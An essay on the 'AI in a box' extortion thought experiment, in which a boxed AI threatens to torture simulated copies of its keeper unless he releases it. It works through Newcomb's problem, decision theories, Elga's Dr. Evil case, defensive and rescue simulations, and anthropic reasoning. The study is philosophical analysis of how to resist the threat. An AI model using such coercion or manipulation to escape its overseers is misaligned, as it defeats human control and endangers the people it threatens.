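# Committing to simulate others as a defence against simulated torture: the argument and the Newcomb analogy

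## What is a threat of simulated suffering, and what is Newcomb's problem?

A threat of simulated suffering is a threat to create a conscious person inside a computer and make that person suffer, usually to coerce someone. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), described the best-known case in 2010. A keeper named Dave guards an AI in a box. The AI can compute and exchange text with Dave on a terminal, but it cannot act on the world unless he lets it out. After failing to persuade him, the AI threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand years of experienced time if he does not release it. It adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and experience everything he has experienced since, and that it will torture only the copies that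 refuse to let it out. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Until that last question, the threat concerns other people. Dave might care a great deal about several million victims, or he might dismiss them because he thinks copies of him are not him. He might also weigh their suffering against what a hostile AI would do to everyone else once it got out. The question gives him reason to doubt his own safety. If the copies have lived through the same five minutes, each of them is also sitting at a terminal, reading the same message and feeling just as sure of being the real Dave. He cannot tell from his experience whether he is one of them. The torture may therefore happen to him, so even a purely selfish Dave has a reason to give in.

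The *original* is the person in the story who lives outside any simulation. A *copy* is a simulated person whose experiences are indistinguishable from the original's up to the moment of choice. *Exposure* is the probability that a person should assign to being one of the tortured. Suppose there are N copies, and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 people reading the message. The copies reason as he does, so if he refuses, they presumably refuse too, and his exposure is N/(N + 1). With three million copies, he has one chance in 3,000,001 of being the original. Philosophers dispute whether he should treat these possibilities as equally likely. Exposure is different from the number of victims, which does not depend on who Dave believes he is.

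Only the original can release the AI. A copy's button is part of the simulation, so a copy that agrees to release the AI releases nothing and gains only its own safety. The AI uses the copies to make the original unsure that his button works.

Readers have looked for details in the story that would let Dave dismiss the threat. The AI speaks in the future tense, but this does not show that Dave is the original, because a copy reliving those five minutes would hear the same words. A more serious objection is that a text terminal probably could not give the AI enough information to rebuild Dave's mind. This is a good reason to think that the AI cannot make accurate copies, but a weaker reason for Dave to think that he is outside the box, because a simulated man with invented memories would have no original to compare himself with. Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that Dave knows,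 from its design, to be trustworthy, which rules out a bluff. With a real machine, doubts about its honesty and computing power might well be enough to dismiss the threat. The thought experiment assumes that the AI is honest and has enough computing power in order to examine what follows.

### Who makes the threat

Armstrong's AI wants something from Dave and models him while it talks to him. Other stories of simulated torture differ in one or both of these features, and a defence that works against one threatener can be useless against another.

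Armstrong's AI is a *present extorter*, which models the victim now and demands something in return for not carrying out its threat. Its behaviour depends on what it expects the victim to do, so the victim has some influence over it. Many people respond to the story by saying that they would switch the machine off at once, and that an AI that could simulate them would foresee this and never make the threat.

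A *future punisher* is an agent that does not exist yet but would later work out how people behaved before its time and torture copies of those whose conduct it disliked. Roko's argument, a much-discussed thought experiment from the same year as Armstrong's, describes such an agent, a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it. A future punisher cannot model anyone today, and by the time it can, the conduct it objects to is over.

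The third possibility is an *indifferent torturer*, an agent that makes no demand. It may be cruel for its own pleasure, or it may simulate people for some other purpose, such as finding out what kind of life they would like best, and put many copies through terrible lives in the process. The agent does not care what the victim has resolved to do, so standing firm will not change how many copies it makes.

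### The two boxes

Suppose the AI ran its copies a minute ago, tortured the ones that refused, and is now waiting for the original's answer. That answer can no longer affect the copies, but it will almost certainly match theirs. Decision theorists have argued for more than half a century about how to choose when somebody has already acted on an accurate prediction of the choice. Their usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) introduced to the field in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

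In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The opaque box was filled or left empty earlier by a *predictor*, an agent or process that accurately forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the box if it expected one-boxing and left it empty if it expected two-boxing, and has since gone away. The person knows all this, and knows that the predictor is very rarely wrong.

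| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells a person to choose the act with the best effects, and its followers take both boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, nothing the person does now can change p, because the predictor has already acted. The opaque box alone is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are always worth $1,000 more. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this with an opaque box that has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see whether it holds the million. Whatever she sees, both boxes together hold more than the opaque box alone. Followers of CDT admit that one-boxers end up richer. They reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal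 Decision Theory* reports, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. On their view, the predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly, and the two-boxer chooses the best option in a worse situation.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells a person to choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Here the probability that the box is full shifts with the choice, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. On that figure one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The predictor need not be nearly so good: with these sums, one-boxing comes out ahead for any accuracy above 50.05%. The standing objection to EDT is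 that it confuses signs with causes. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to make this case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT in its standard form gives up smoking so as not to receive bad news, though giving it up protects nobody. (Some refined versions of EDT allow smoking, but they also recommend two-boxing.)

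*Policy-based theories* tell a person to choose the rule that gives the best results when adopted everywhere the same reasoning is run. The main ones are functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Followers of FDT, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, ask "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A good predictor contains a model of the person, so its forecast matches the person's choice, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. A person who imagines one-boxing should therefore also imagine a full box, so a follower of FDT one-boxes. A lesion contains no model of anybody, so a follower of FDT goes on smoking. Wei Dai set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which starts from a decision procedure written as a program. If the program gives a certain output for a certain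 input, then every process that runs it on that input gets that output. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai published the idea, defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, a complete plan from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything.

The influence that policy-based theorists have in mind is called *acausal* because it works through prediction or similarity of reasoning, with no signal passing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two people in separate rooms who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of CDT defect because neither person can affect the other. Followers of FDT cooperate because the same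 reasoning produces both choices, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. The example is relevant to Dave because his copies also reason identically in separate places.

Critics think that this way of reasoning goes badly wrong when a person can see that the policy has failed. In a case devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells with some changes, a person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cost a few hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is free of charge, unless a predictor expected the person to choose the right, in which case it holds a bomb that will burn the person to death. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the person can see the bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of always choosing left looks excellent, since it saves the cleaning at a vanishingly small risk, and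 FDT accordingly recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in plain view. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist and the author of *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the standard by which such advice could count as rational, namely that people who follow it tend to do better. He points to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. There the two-boxer can see that taking both brings an extra $1,000 for certain, and Schwarz holds that two-boxing is plainly right even though nearly all one-boxers end up with a million. I̶t̶ 

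matters to Dave as well, because a keeper who refuses the boxed AI on grounds of policy accepts a terrible result if he turns out to be a copy.

Philosophers disagree about the answer. Of the 1,071 people who answered the question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest survey in that series, 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one. Most of the rest gave another answer, such as being undecided. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Support for two boxes, CDT's answer, was much higher among the 48 decision theorists who responded, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

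### Binding oneself in advance

The disagreement nearly disappears if the person can act before the predictor does. *Precommitment* means binding oneself now to a later action that one might not then want to take. Yudkowsky imagines people whose resolutions take effect automatically, with no chance to reconsider. If such a person resolves to take only the opaque box, and does so before the predictor examines them, the resolution causes the predictor to put the million in. Followers of CDT can consistently endorse this resolution, even if they will later wish they could take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box although one-boxing itself remains irrational.

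The remaining dispute concerns people who made no such resolution in time. A follower of CDT who meets the boxes unprepared takes both. Followers of UDT don't need to resolve in advance, because they act as if they had already made every commitment they would have wanted to make. For CDT, the resolution has to come before the forecast, because it works by changing what the predictor finds.

One proposed defence against Armstrong's AI is a precommitment. Dave resolves that, if he ever has the means, he will run far more simulations of people in his position than the AI does, and reward those who refuse. This would not rescue any of the AI's victims, but it is supposed to make Dave's own torture less likely, because most people reading the AI's message would then be in simulations that reward refusal.

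## How could simulating others lower someone's own risk?

A reader proposed this defence in a comment on Armstrong's February 2010 post. In the reader's version, Dave commits to a plan for the distant future. Once he has built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, he will ask it to colonise every part of the universe it can still reach. It will then use a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources to simulate Dave at the terminal, over and over. Each simulation will start where the boxed AI's copies started and repeat everything he has experienced since. Any copy that refuses to let the AI out will get a surprise party, then a blissful life of a kind no human has yet had. The reader called these runs *defensive simulations*.

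The reader argued that if Dave is sincere, he should think refusing is much more likely to bring him a party than torture. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some more plausible than others.

The reader assumed that the boxed AI has only as much computing power as fits into a box about a metre across, built with the technology of the day. A galaxy has room for vastly more, so the defensive simulations would easily outnumber the AI's. But other readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that the AI need not torture anyone inside the box. It could commit to torturing Dave's copies later if it ever escaped by some other route, or other AIs with the same goals might do so for it. The size of the box would then not limit the number of victims. Dave would have to believe instead that friendly machines will end up with far more computing power than hostile ones.

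Dave must also expect to build a superintelligence that does as he asks. One reader pointed out that somebody has to let at least one AI out before it can colonise anything. So the defence is available only to a keeper who expects to eventually solve the problem that made people lock the AI in a box.

The defensive copies also have to be convincing. If they noticed anything odd about their surroundings, a Dave who noticed nothing odd could conclude that he was not one of them, and the copies would not improve his odds. To make convincing copies, the superintelligence would need a record of Dave's mind during those five minutes, or some way to reconstruct it long afterwards.

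Finally, Dave has to count a copy that will exist in a million years as one of the people he might be now, and give it the same weight as a copy in the box. The reader took this for granted. (Whether anyone would keep the promise once the danger had passed is a separate problem.)

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga had already argued for counting in this way in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), using a story much like Armstrong's. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the letter. If Dup does whatever corresponds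 to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

Elga thinks Dr. Evil would be trusting his memory too much if he replied that he was sure who he was before the letter came, and that learning about a deluded duplicate in a laboratory doesn't change this. He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that at two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't conclude that it is one o'clock, because he would remember no earlier waking at two either. Similarly, Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as a young mastermind can't show that he isn't the duplicate, because the duplicate has them too.

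Elga's *indifference principle* gives this doubt a probability. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A *centered world* is a possible world with one person at one time marked in it. Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they share a possible world and the people marked in them have experiences that feel exactly alike. He holds that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. Dr. Evil should therefore be 50% confident that he is Dup.

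Under this definition, the people may live at different times, as O'Leary at one o'clock and O'Leary at two do, so copies of Dave in the distant future can count equally with copies in the box. But they must belong to the same possible world, so the principle covers only copies that exist, or will exist, in the world Dave is actually in. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all situations that feel the same deserve equal credence, since everyone would then have to give even odds to being a deluded brain in a vat. So if Dave thinks there is an even chance that nobody will ever run the defensive simulations, then on the simplest calculation his exposure stays near 50%, however many he has promised.

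Elga's argument for even odds starts with a simpler case of duplication, with a coin toss added. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate him whatever the result, and in the morning the two men wake up feeling exactly the same. Each man has four possibilities to consider: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), or tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what each man should believe.

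1. His credence in heads should be 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he supposes that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, since the researchers made a duplicate either way.
3. If he supposes that either HA or TD is true, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

The second claim means that HA/(HA + TA) = 10%, and the third that HA/(HA + TD) = 10%, so TA and TD must be equal. Al's total credence in tails is 90%, so TA and TD are 45% each. The second claim then implies that HA is 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is HA + TA = 5% + 45% = 50%, so his credence that he is the duplicate is also 50%.

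Elga admits that the third claim is controversial and defends it with a variant of the story in which the researchers let only one man wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other into a coma. The man who wakes knows that either HA or TD is true. If he were entitled to trust his memories of being Al, he could conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al could have worked out the night before that whoever woke up would be entitled to conclude this, whichever way the coin fell. Elga thinks that must be wrong. Someone was going to wake up with these memories in any case, so having them is no evidence about how the coin landed.

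Some later critics reply that this reasoning is circular, because the man must assume indifference to treat his waking as uninformative. Weatherson (2005) argues more broadly in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, with risk, where they are known, and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases. These objections weaken Armstrong's threat as well as the defence, because the boxed AI relies on the same counting to frighten Dave. A keeper who rejects that counting therefore has less reason to run defensive simulations.

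Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but the same principle would have given Dr. Evil a way to protect himself. Before the letter came, he could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each with experiences matching his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. If he had installed 300, then 302 people would be reading the letter, including Dr. Evil and Dup. If Dr. Evil refuses, he will be tortured only if he is Dup, a chance of 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. If he surrenders, he will be tortured if he is one of the brains, a chance of more than 99%, so he should now refuse. The Force could have prepared thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have answered with millions. It makes Elga uneasy that "the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of brain race."

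A referee of Elga's paper objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, so if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them. Elga answers that Dr. Evil can trust the memory as a record of what Dr. Evil did while doubting that he himself is Dr. Evil. Dave can treat his memory of making the commitment the same way.

Still, the two defences differ in two ways. Dr. Evil's brains are already in their vats when the letter arrives, while Dave has only a promise. Dr. Evil also threatens his own copies, while Dave offers his a reward, and this difference affects how many copies each of them needs.

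### How many copies are enough?

Let T be the number of copies that the AI will torture for refusing, and R the number that will receive a reward for refusing. Counting the original, 1 + T + R people are at the terminal. If Dave refuses and the others do as he does, then on Elga's principle his exposure is

exposure = T / (1 + T + R).

The table keeps the number of tortured copies at a million while the number of rewarded copies grows. The last column shows how bad torture can be, relative to how good the reward is, before refusing becomes a bad bet for Dave.

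| Tortured copies (T) | Rewarded copies (R) | Exposure of someone who refuses | Refusing pays if torture is less than this many times as bad as the reward is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9999% | never pays |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 50% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | about 10% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | about 0.1% | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 999,999 |

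The defensive simulations lower exposure only by adding untortured copies (*dilution*), so the number of victims is one million in every row.

Low exposure is not enough to make refusal worthwhile. Say that the reward is worth one unit of welfare to a copy that receives it, and that torture costs S units. The expected value of refusing is then (R − S × T)/(1 + T + R). A copy that gives in gets neither torture nor reward, so the expected value of giving in is roughly zero, if Dave ignores the small chance that he is the original. Refusing therefore pays only when

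R > S × T.

If torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, it takes more than ten billion rewarded copies to outweigh a million tortured ones. Dave would need to bring his exposure below about 0.01%, so 0.1% would be much too high. (In general, if torture is S times as bad as the reward is good, exposure has to fall below about 1/(1 + S).) A thousand years of torture is hard to weigh against any reward, and a careful Dave might well put S far higher than 10,000. But the calculation leaves out the harm that giving in would do to everyone else if he turned out to be the original, which could be a strong reason to refuse even when his own odds are poor.

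The reader who proposed the defence made an exception for negative utilitarians, who think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. For them S is enormous. If S is a billion, a million tortured copies require a million billion rewarded ones, which may be more than a share of one galaxy can supply. On the strictest version of the view, bliss counts for nothing, so no value of R is high enough. A copy can then avoid all risk of torture only by giving in. The reader called such people extremely vulnerable to threats of this kind, and advised them to abandon negative utilitarianism by seeking out pleasurable experiences and cultivating a more positive outlook. That would change what they care about, but the defence would still fail for anyone who held the view.

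Dr. Evil's brains in vats would work better for a negative utilitarian. Suppose that T copies face torture for refusing and D copies face equally bad torture for surrendering. Refusing is then safer whenever D is greater than T, and S doesn't matter because both choices risk the same torture. Three hundred brains are therefore more than enough to outweigh one duplicate, however bad the torture is. If every copy reasons as Dr. Evil does and refuses, he never has to carry out his threat. But he has to be ready to torture any copy that surrenders, and it is hard to imagine someone who cares above all about suffering setting up such a machine.

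In both versions the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' copies, so multiplying both numbers by a thousand barely changes the odds. This is why the reader began by assuming that the threatener's computer was small.

### Rescue simulations

A few months after Armstrong's post, a user called PeerInfinity mentioned a related idea on the same website, *rescue simulations*, which involved no threat. The comment appeared under Roko's post about a punishing future AI. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko published the post on 23 July 2010, and Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, deleted it within four hours. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, and that he deleted the post because he saw no benefit in exposing people to ideas of that type and feared that some variant might do harm. LessWrong's own entry, *Roko's Basilisk*,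 reproduces his statement.

Another user then spelled the idea out. A future friendly AI might share the human wish that the suffering in history had never happened. It could not change the past, but could run large numbers of simulations of history in which somebody or something averts each disaster. The user asked how confident someone about to suffer something terrible should be that they are in a rescue simulation and have nothing to fear. If the AI runs 999 rescue simulations for each real disaster, the answer under the indifference principle is 99.9%.

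The same user also asked whether a disaster that has already struck is evidence that nobody will ever build a friendly AI. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a future AI will run 999 rescue simulations of each disaster and that it will run none. If the AI runs them, only one person in a thousand sees the disaster happen, and if it runs none, everyone does. On this way of counting, a person who sees the disaster happen should become less confident in the rescue simulations, going from 50% to about 0.1%, so a car crash would be strong evidence about what machines will do in the far future. Philosophers who favour other rules for self-locating belief get a different answer. The user meant both questions to discredit hopes and fears about future superintelligences by showing that they lead to absurd conclusions.

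In a rescue simulation the original suffers and the simulated people escape, which reverses Armstrong's story, where the copies suffer and the original is in no danger of torture. Rescue simulations also involve no threatener, so the idea applies as readily to illness and accidents as to cruelty.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the risks of AI, has worked it out in the most detail. Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, begins with the screams he once heard from a burning house in which a girl died, and asks whether anyone could still do something for people who suffered like that in the past. He also has in mind *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, such as an AI that tortures people forever. His unit is the *observer-moment*, one person's experience at one instant, and he writes S(t) for the experience of a sufferer S at time t. An earlier forum version,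 *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, sets out the procedure as follows. ("Indexical uncertainty" is another name for uncertainty about which person, or which moment, one is.)

1. An evil AI is torturing someone, whose present experience is S(t), in a part of reality that no rescuer can reach.
2. A benevolent superintelligence creates 1,000 copies of S(t), pain included.
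3. The sufferer cannot tell which of the 1,001 instances she is, so she should be 99.9% confident that she is in one of the benevolent AI's simulations.
4. The benevolent AI gives each of its copies a next moment, S(t+1), in which the pain begins to fade. It fades by degrees so that each moment still follows naturally from the one before.
5. Each copy goes on to a life of its own that becomes happier and happier. The AI may later merge some of these lives to save computing power.
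6. Meanwhile the evil AI produces its own next moment, in which the torture continues, and the benevolent AI repeats the procedure from there.

A thousand copies at every step may be unnecessary. With one copy per step, the sufferer's chance of still being in the original timeline halves each time, so after ten steps it is 1 in 1,024.

The benevolent AI does not know who is suffering beyond its reach, or who suffered in the past without leaving a record. Turchin proposes that it generate minds at random until it has covered every possible one. No single AI has the resources for this, so he supposes that benevolent AIs in many separate universes would divide the work without communicating, each choosing its share at random. The scheme therefore depends on everything possible existing somewhere, and on benevolent AIs being much more common than evil ones.

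The forum version has an obvious drawback, which Turchin acknowledged: step 2 creates a thousand new moments of agony for every one that already exists. He suggested at first that very short pains might not matter much, because a person can bear a tenth of a second of almost anything. A commenter replied that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a second of it. Another said that a plan to prevent suffering has probably gone wrong if it involves simulating huge numbers of people in agony.

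Turchin's later version removes step 2. Instead of copying S(t), the benevolent AI starts with the next moment, in which the person remembers the pain but no longer feels it. In *Back to the Future*, he gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer at midnight. One second later, an AI creates 1,000 copies of her and tells each one that she is cured. Turchin argues that if a copy is as good as the original, the patient can expect with 99.9% probability that she will next find herself well.

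This avoids the extra agony, but Elga's principle no longer supports the conclusion, because it applies to people who cannot tell which of several copies they are. At midnight there is only one patient, and she knows where she is. A second later there are 1,001, and the one who is still dying knows she is not among the cured. Turchin needs a claim about what the patient should expect to happen to her next, and he takes it from a theory of personal identity. On this theory, a later moment belongs to the same person as an earlier one if it includes a memory of the earlier one, even without any physical or causal connection between them. The patient then has 1,001 equally valid continuations, and 1,000 of them are well. Somebody who thinks that a person lasts only as long as her own brain will say that the patient is still dying and that the cured are a thousand other people with her memories.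 One commenter on the forum version took roughly this view, and wrote that a happy copy would feel like a completely different person and be no comfort.

Turchin replies that the worst dangers also depend on the theory that a copy of a person is the same person. If a copy is not the original, no future AI can bring the dead back to torture them. This is a fair reply when the threat is a future punisher, but it doesn't apply to the cancer patient or the girl in the burning house, whose pain was real whether or not a copy counts as the same person. Turchin doesn't treat the theory as certain, and thinks a sufferer might reasonably give the whole scheme a 10–50% chance of working.

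Turchin also considers copying the moment before the suffering starts, S(t−1), and giving most of the copies a pleasant future. This is close to Dave's defence, since Dave's copies are also in no pain while they sit at the terminal. It can make a person less likely to fall into hell, as Turchin puts it, but it helps someone less if they have been there for a long time, because their earlier moments were hellish too.

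Evil AIs could use the same strategy and try to make more copies of people than the benevolent AIs do. Turchin expects them to fail, because they will have far fewer resources or will be unable to cooperate with one another. But he concedes that an evil AI that spent an entire universe's resources on torturing one randomly chosen person might succeed.

Several commenters on the forum post doubted that the scheme would achieve anything even if it worked. They argued that the original moments of suffering would still happen, and that an AI that wanted to add happiness could create happy people without making them resemble anyone who had suffered. Turchin accepted that his scheme would not reduce the number of suffering moments. He thinks it offers a quick escape from each one, and that a short agony is much less bad than one with no end in sight. The commenter he was answering cared about moments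 of experience, not whose they were, and remained unconvinced.

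## Does creating more copies really change the odds?

Dave's defence assumes that he can improve his own prospects by resolving to create people who do not exist yet. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells several stories in which such resolutions seem to give people magical powers.

In Bostrom's Lazy Adam story, Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of getting up to hunt, so he and Eve form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer appearing is ordinarily one in ten thousand. Bostrom argues that Adam can now stay at home and expect the deer.

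The argument depends on the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the rule that a person should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, at any time, in some chosen group. That group is the *reference class*, and in this story it contains every intelligent observer who ever lives. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the only humans ever, so a human drawn at random is certain to be one of the first two. If it does not come, suppose that two billion humans will ever live. A human drawn at random then has one chance in a billion of being one of the first two. Adam knows that he is one of them. By Bayes' theorem, he should multiply the prior probability of each outcome by the probability of his being so early if that outcome occurs:

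- deer: 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001
- no deer: 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000001

The figure for the deer is about 100,000 times the figure for no deer, so Adam should think the chance that no deer will come is only about one in 100,000. He can repeat the trick, but the number of descendants he must intend to have rises quickly, reaching about 10⁴⁰ if he relies on it for ten mornings.

In Eve's Card Trick, Adam shuffles a deck of cards in the morning. Later, Eve decides she wants the top card to be the queen of spades, and the couple resolve to have a child unless it is. The same reasoning makes her almost certain that the queen is on top, although the shuffle settled the order of the cards before she chose one.

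People might actually be able to carry out the plan in Bostrom's third story. In the year 2100, an all-powerful world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Astronomers put the chance of each burst at 90%. The government resolves that, for each burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live by a factor of m. With a single burst and m = 1,000, the probability UN++ should assign to the burst falls from 90% to about 0.9%.

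Bostrom thinks that if Adam had really tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come, because his intention would have made no difference to where the deer in the area were. An intelligent observer outside the reference class, who knew everything Adam knows about the situation but was not Adam, should still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. Adam's intention indicates a deer without causing one, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Adam is reasoning correctly by the standard of SSA, but he is mistaken. Bostrom does not blame SSA for this, because any method of reasoning from probabilities will mislead some people in very unusual positions, and Adam's is about as unusual as a position can be. But he still finds what SSA implies Adam should believe deeply counterintuitive, and takes it as a reason to look for a more general theory in which the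 reference class can vary.

Dave resembles Eve with her card. By the time he reads the AI's message, he is already either in the room or in the box, and no later simulation can move him. At most, his resolution can be evidence about where he is. But Dave is in one way better placed than Adam, who expects a deer that an outside observer does not. If the defensive simulations are certain to run, Dave and an outside observer can agree about everything that will happen, including how many copies suffer and how many get a party. Dave only adds a judgement about which of those people he is, and Elga's indifference principle is enough for that. The difficulty arises when the simulations may never run, because Dave's opinion about who he is then affects his forecast of what will happen.

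### When the rewarded copies may never exist

Let q be the probability, judged from outside, that someone will eventually run the defensive simulations. In the previous section's exposure formula, q was 1. If q is lower, Dave is unsure which world he lives in and who he is in it, and philosophers disagree about how to combine these two kinds of uncertainty.

The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? A follower of SSA answers 1/2, because Beauty was going to wake at least once either way. The main alternative is the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*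 (Armstrong, 2011) defines it as reasoning as if one were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, given what one knows. There are three possible awakenings, one with heads and two with tails, so a follower of SIA answers 1/3.

In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) expresses both rules as adjustments to a prior probability. For each possible world, let n be the number of people in it who have the same evidence as you, and r the number who are in your reference class.

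- SSA: weight of a world = prior × n/r
- SIA: weight of a world = prior × n

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Both rules then divide each world's probability equally, as Elga does, among the people in that world who cannot tell themselves apart.

Now suppose that the AI tortures a million copies (T), that Dave has promised 999 million rewarded copies (R), and that q is only 0.01. Everyone at a terminal refuses.

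| | Nobody runs the defensive simulations | Somebody runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 99% | 1% |
| People at the terminal | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000,001 |
| Copies tortured | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exposure in that world | 99.9999% | 0.1% |
| Probability of that world under SSA | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of that world under SIA | 9% | 91% |

For SSA, take the reference class to be the people at the terminal. They all have the same evidence, so n/r is 1 in both worlds and the prior probabilities stay as they are. Dave's exposure is

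0.99 × 0.999999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.99, or 99%.

For SIA, the weights are 0.99 × 1,000,001 ≈ 990,000 and 0.01 × 1,000,000,001 ≈ 10,000,000. The world with the defensive simulations therefore gets about 91% of the total, and Dave's exposure is

0.09 × 0.999999 + 0.91 × 0.001 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

To see why the answers differ so much, suppose the whole story happens a hundred times and somebody runs the defensive simulations in just one of them. In the other 99, nearly everyone who refuses is tortured. SSA gives this answer because it assigns a probability to each story before considering who Dave might be in it. But the one exceptional story contains a billion people, far more than the other 99 put together. SIA counts people across all hundred stories, and of the roughly 1.1 billion at terminals, only 100 million, or about 9%, are tortured copies. Armstrong points out that long-run frequencies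 cannot settle the matter, because they depend on whether one counts the experiments or the awakenings.

Whether the defence works for Dave depends largely on which rule he uses. Under SSA, his exposure can never fall much below 1 − q, however many copies he promises. If torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, refusing is worthwhile only if he is more than 99.99% sure that somebody will run the simulations. Under SIA, his exposure is T/(1 + T + qR), so he can make up for a lower chance that the simulations will be run by promising more copies. If q is 1%, he needs a trillion rewarded copies instead of the ten billion he needed before.

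SSA and SIA also disagree about rescue simulations. The earlier calculation used SSA, and seeing a car crash lowered a person's confidence in rescue simulations from 50% to about 0.1%. Under SIA, the person would start out 99.9% confident in these simulations, because they multiply the number of people about to crash. Seeing the crash happen would then lower that confidence to 50%, which only cancels the increase that came from SIA.

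Each rule has an awkward consequence in Dave's case. Under SSA, the 99% depends on limiting the reference class to people at the terminal. Suppose the class also includes a hundred billion other people, who exist whether or not anyone keeps the promise. People at the terminal are then a small fraction of the class in both worlds, but the fraction is nearly a thousand times larger in the world with the defensive simulations. SSA therefore favours that world, and Dave's exposure drops to about 9%, almost the same as under SIA. Armstrong describes this effect in general terms and calls it puzzling, because the limits of a reference class can seem somewhat arbitrary. Dave would need to know who belongs in the class to know whether to be terrified, and he can't work that out from his situation.

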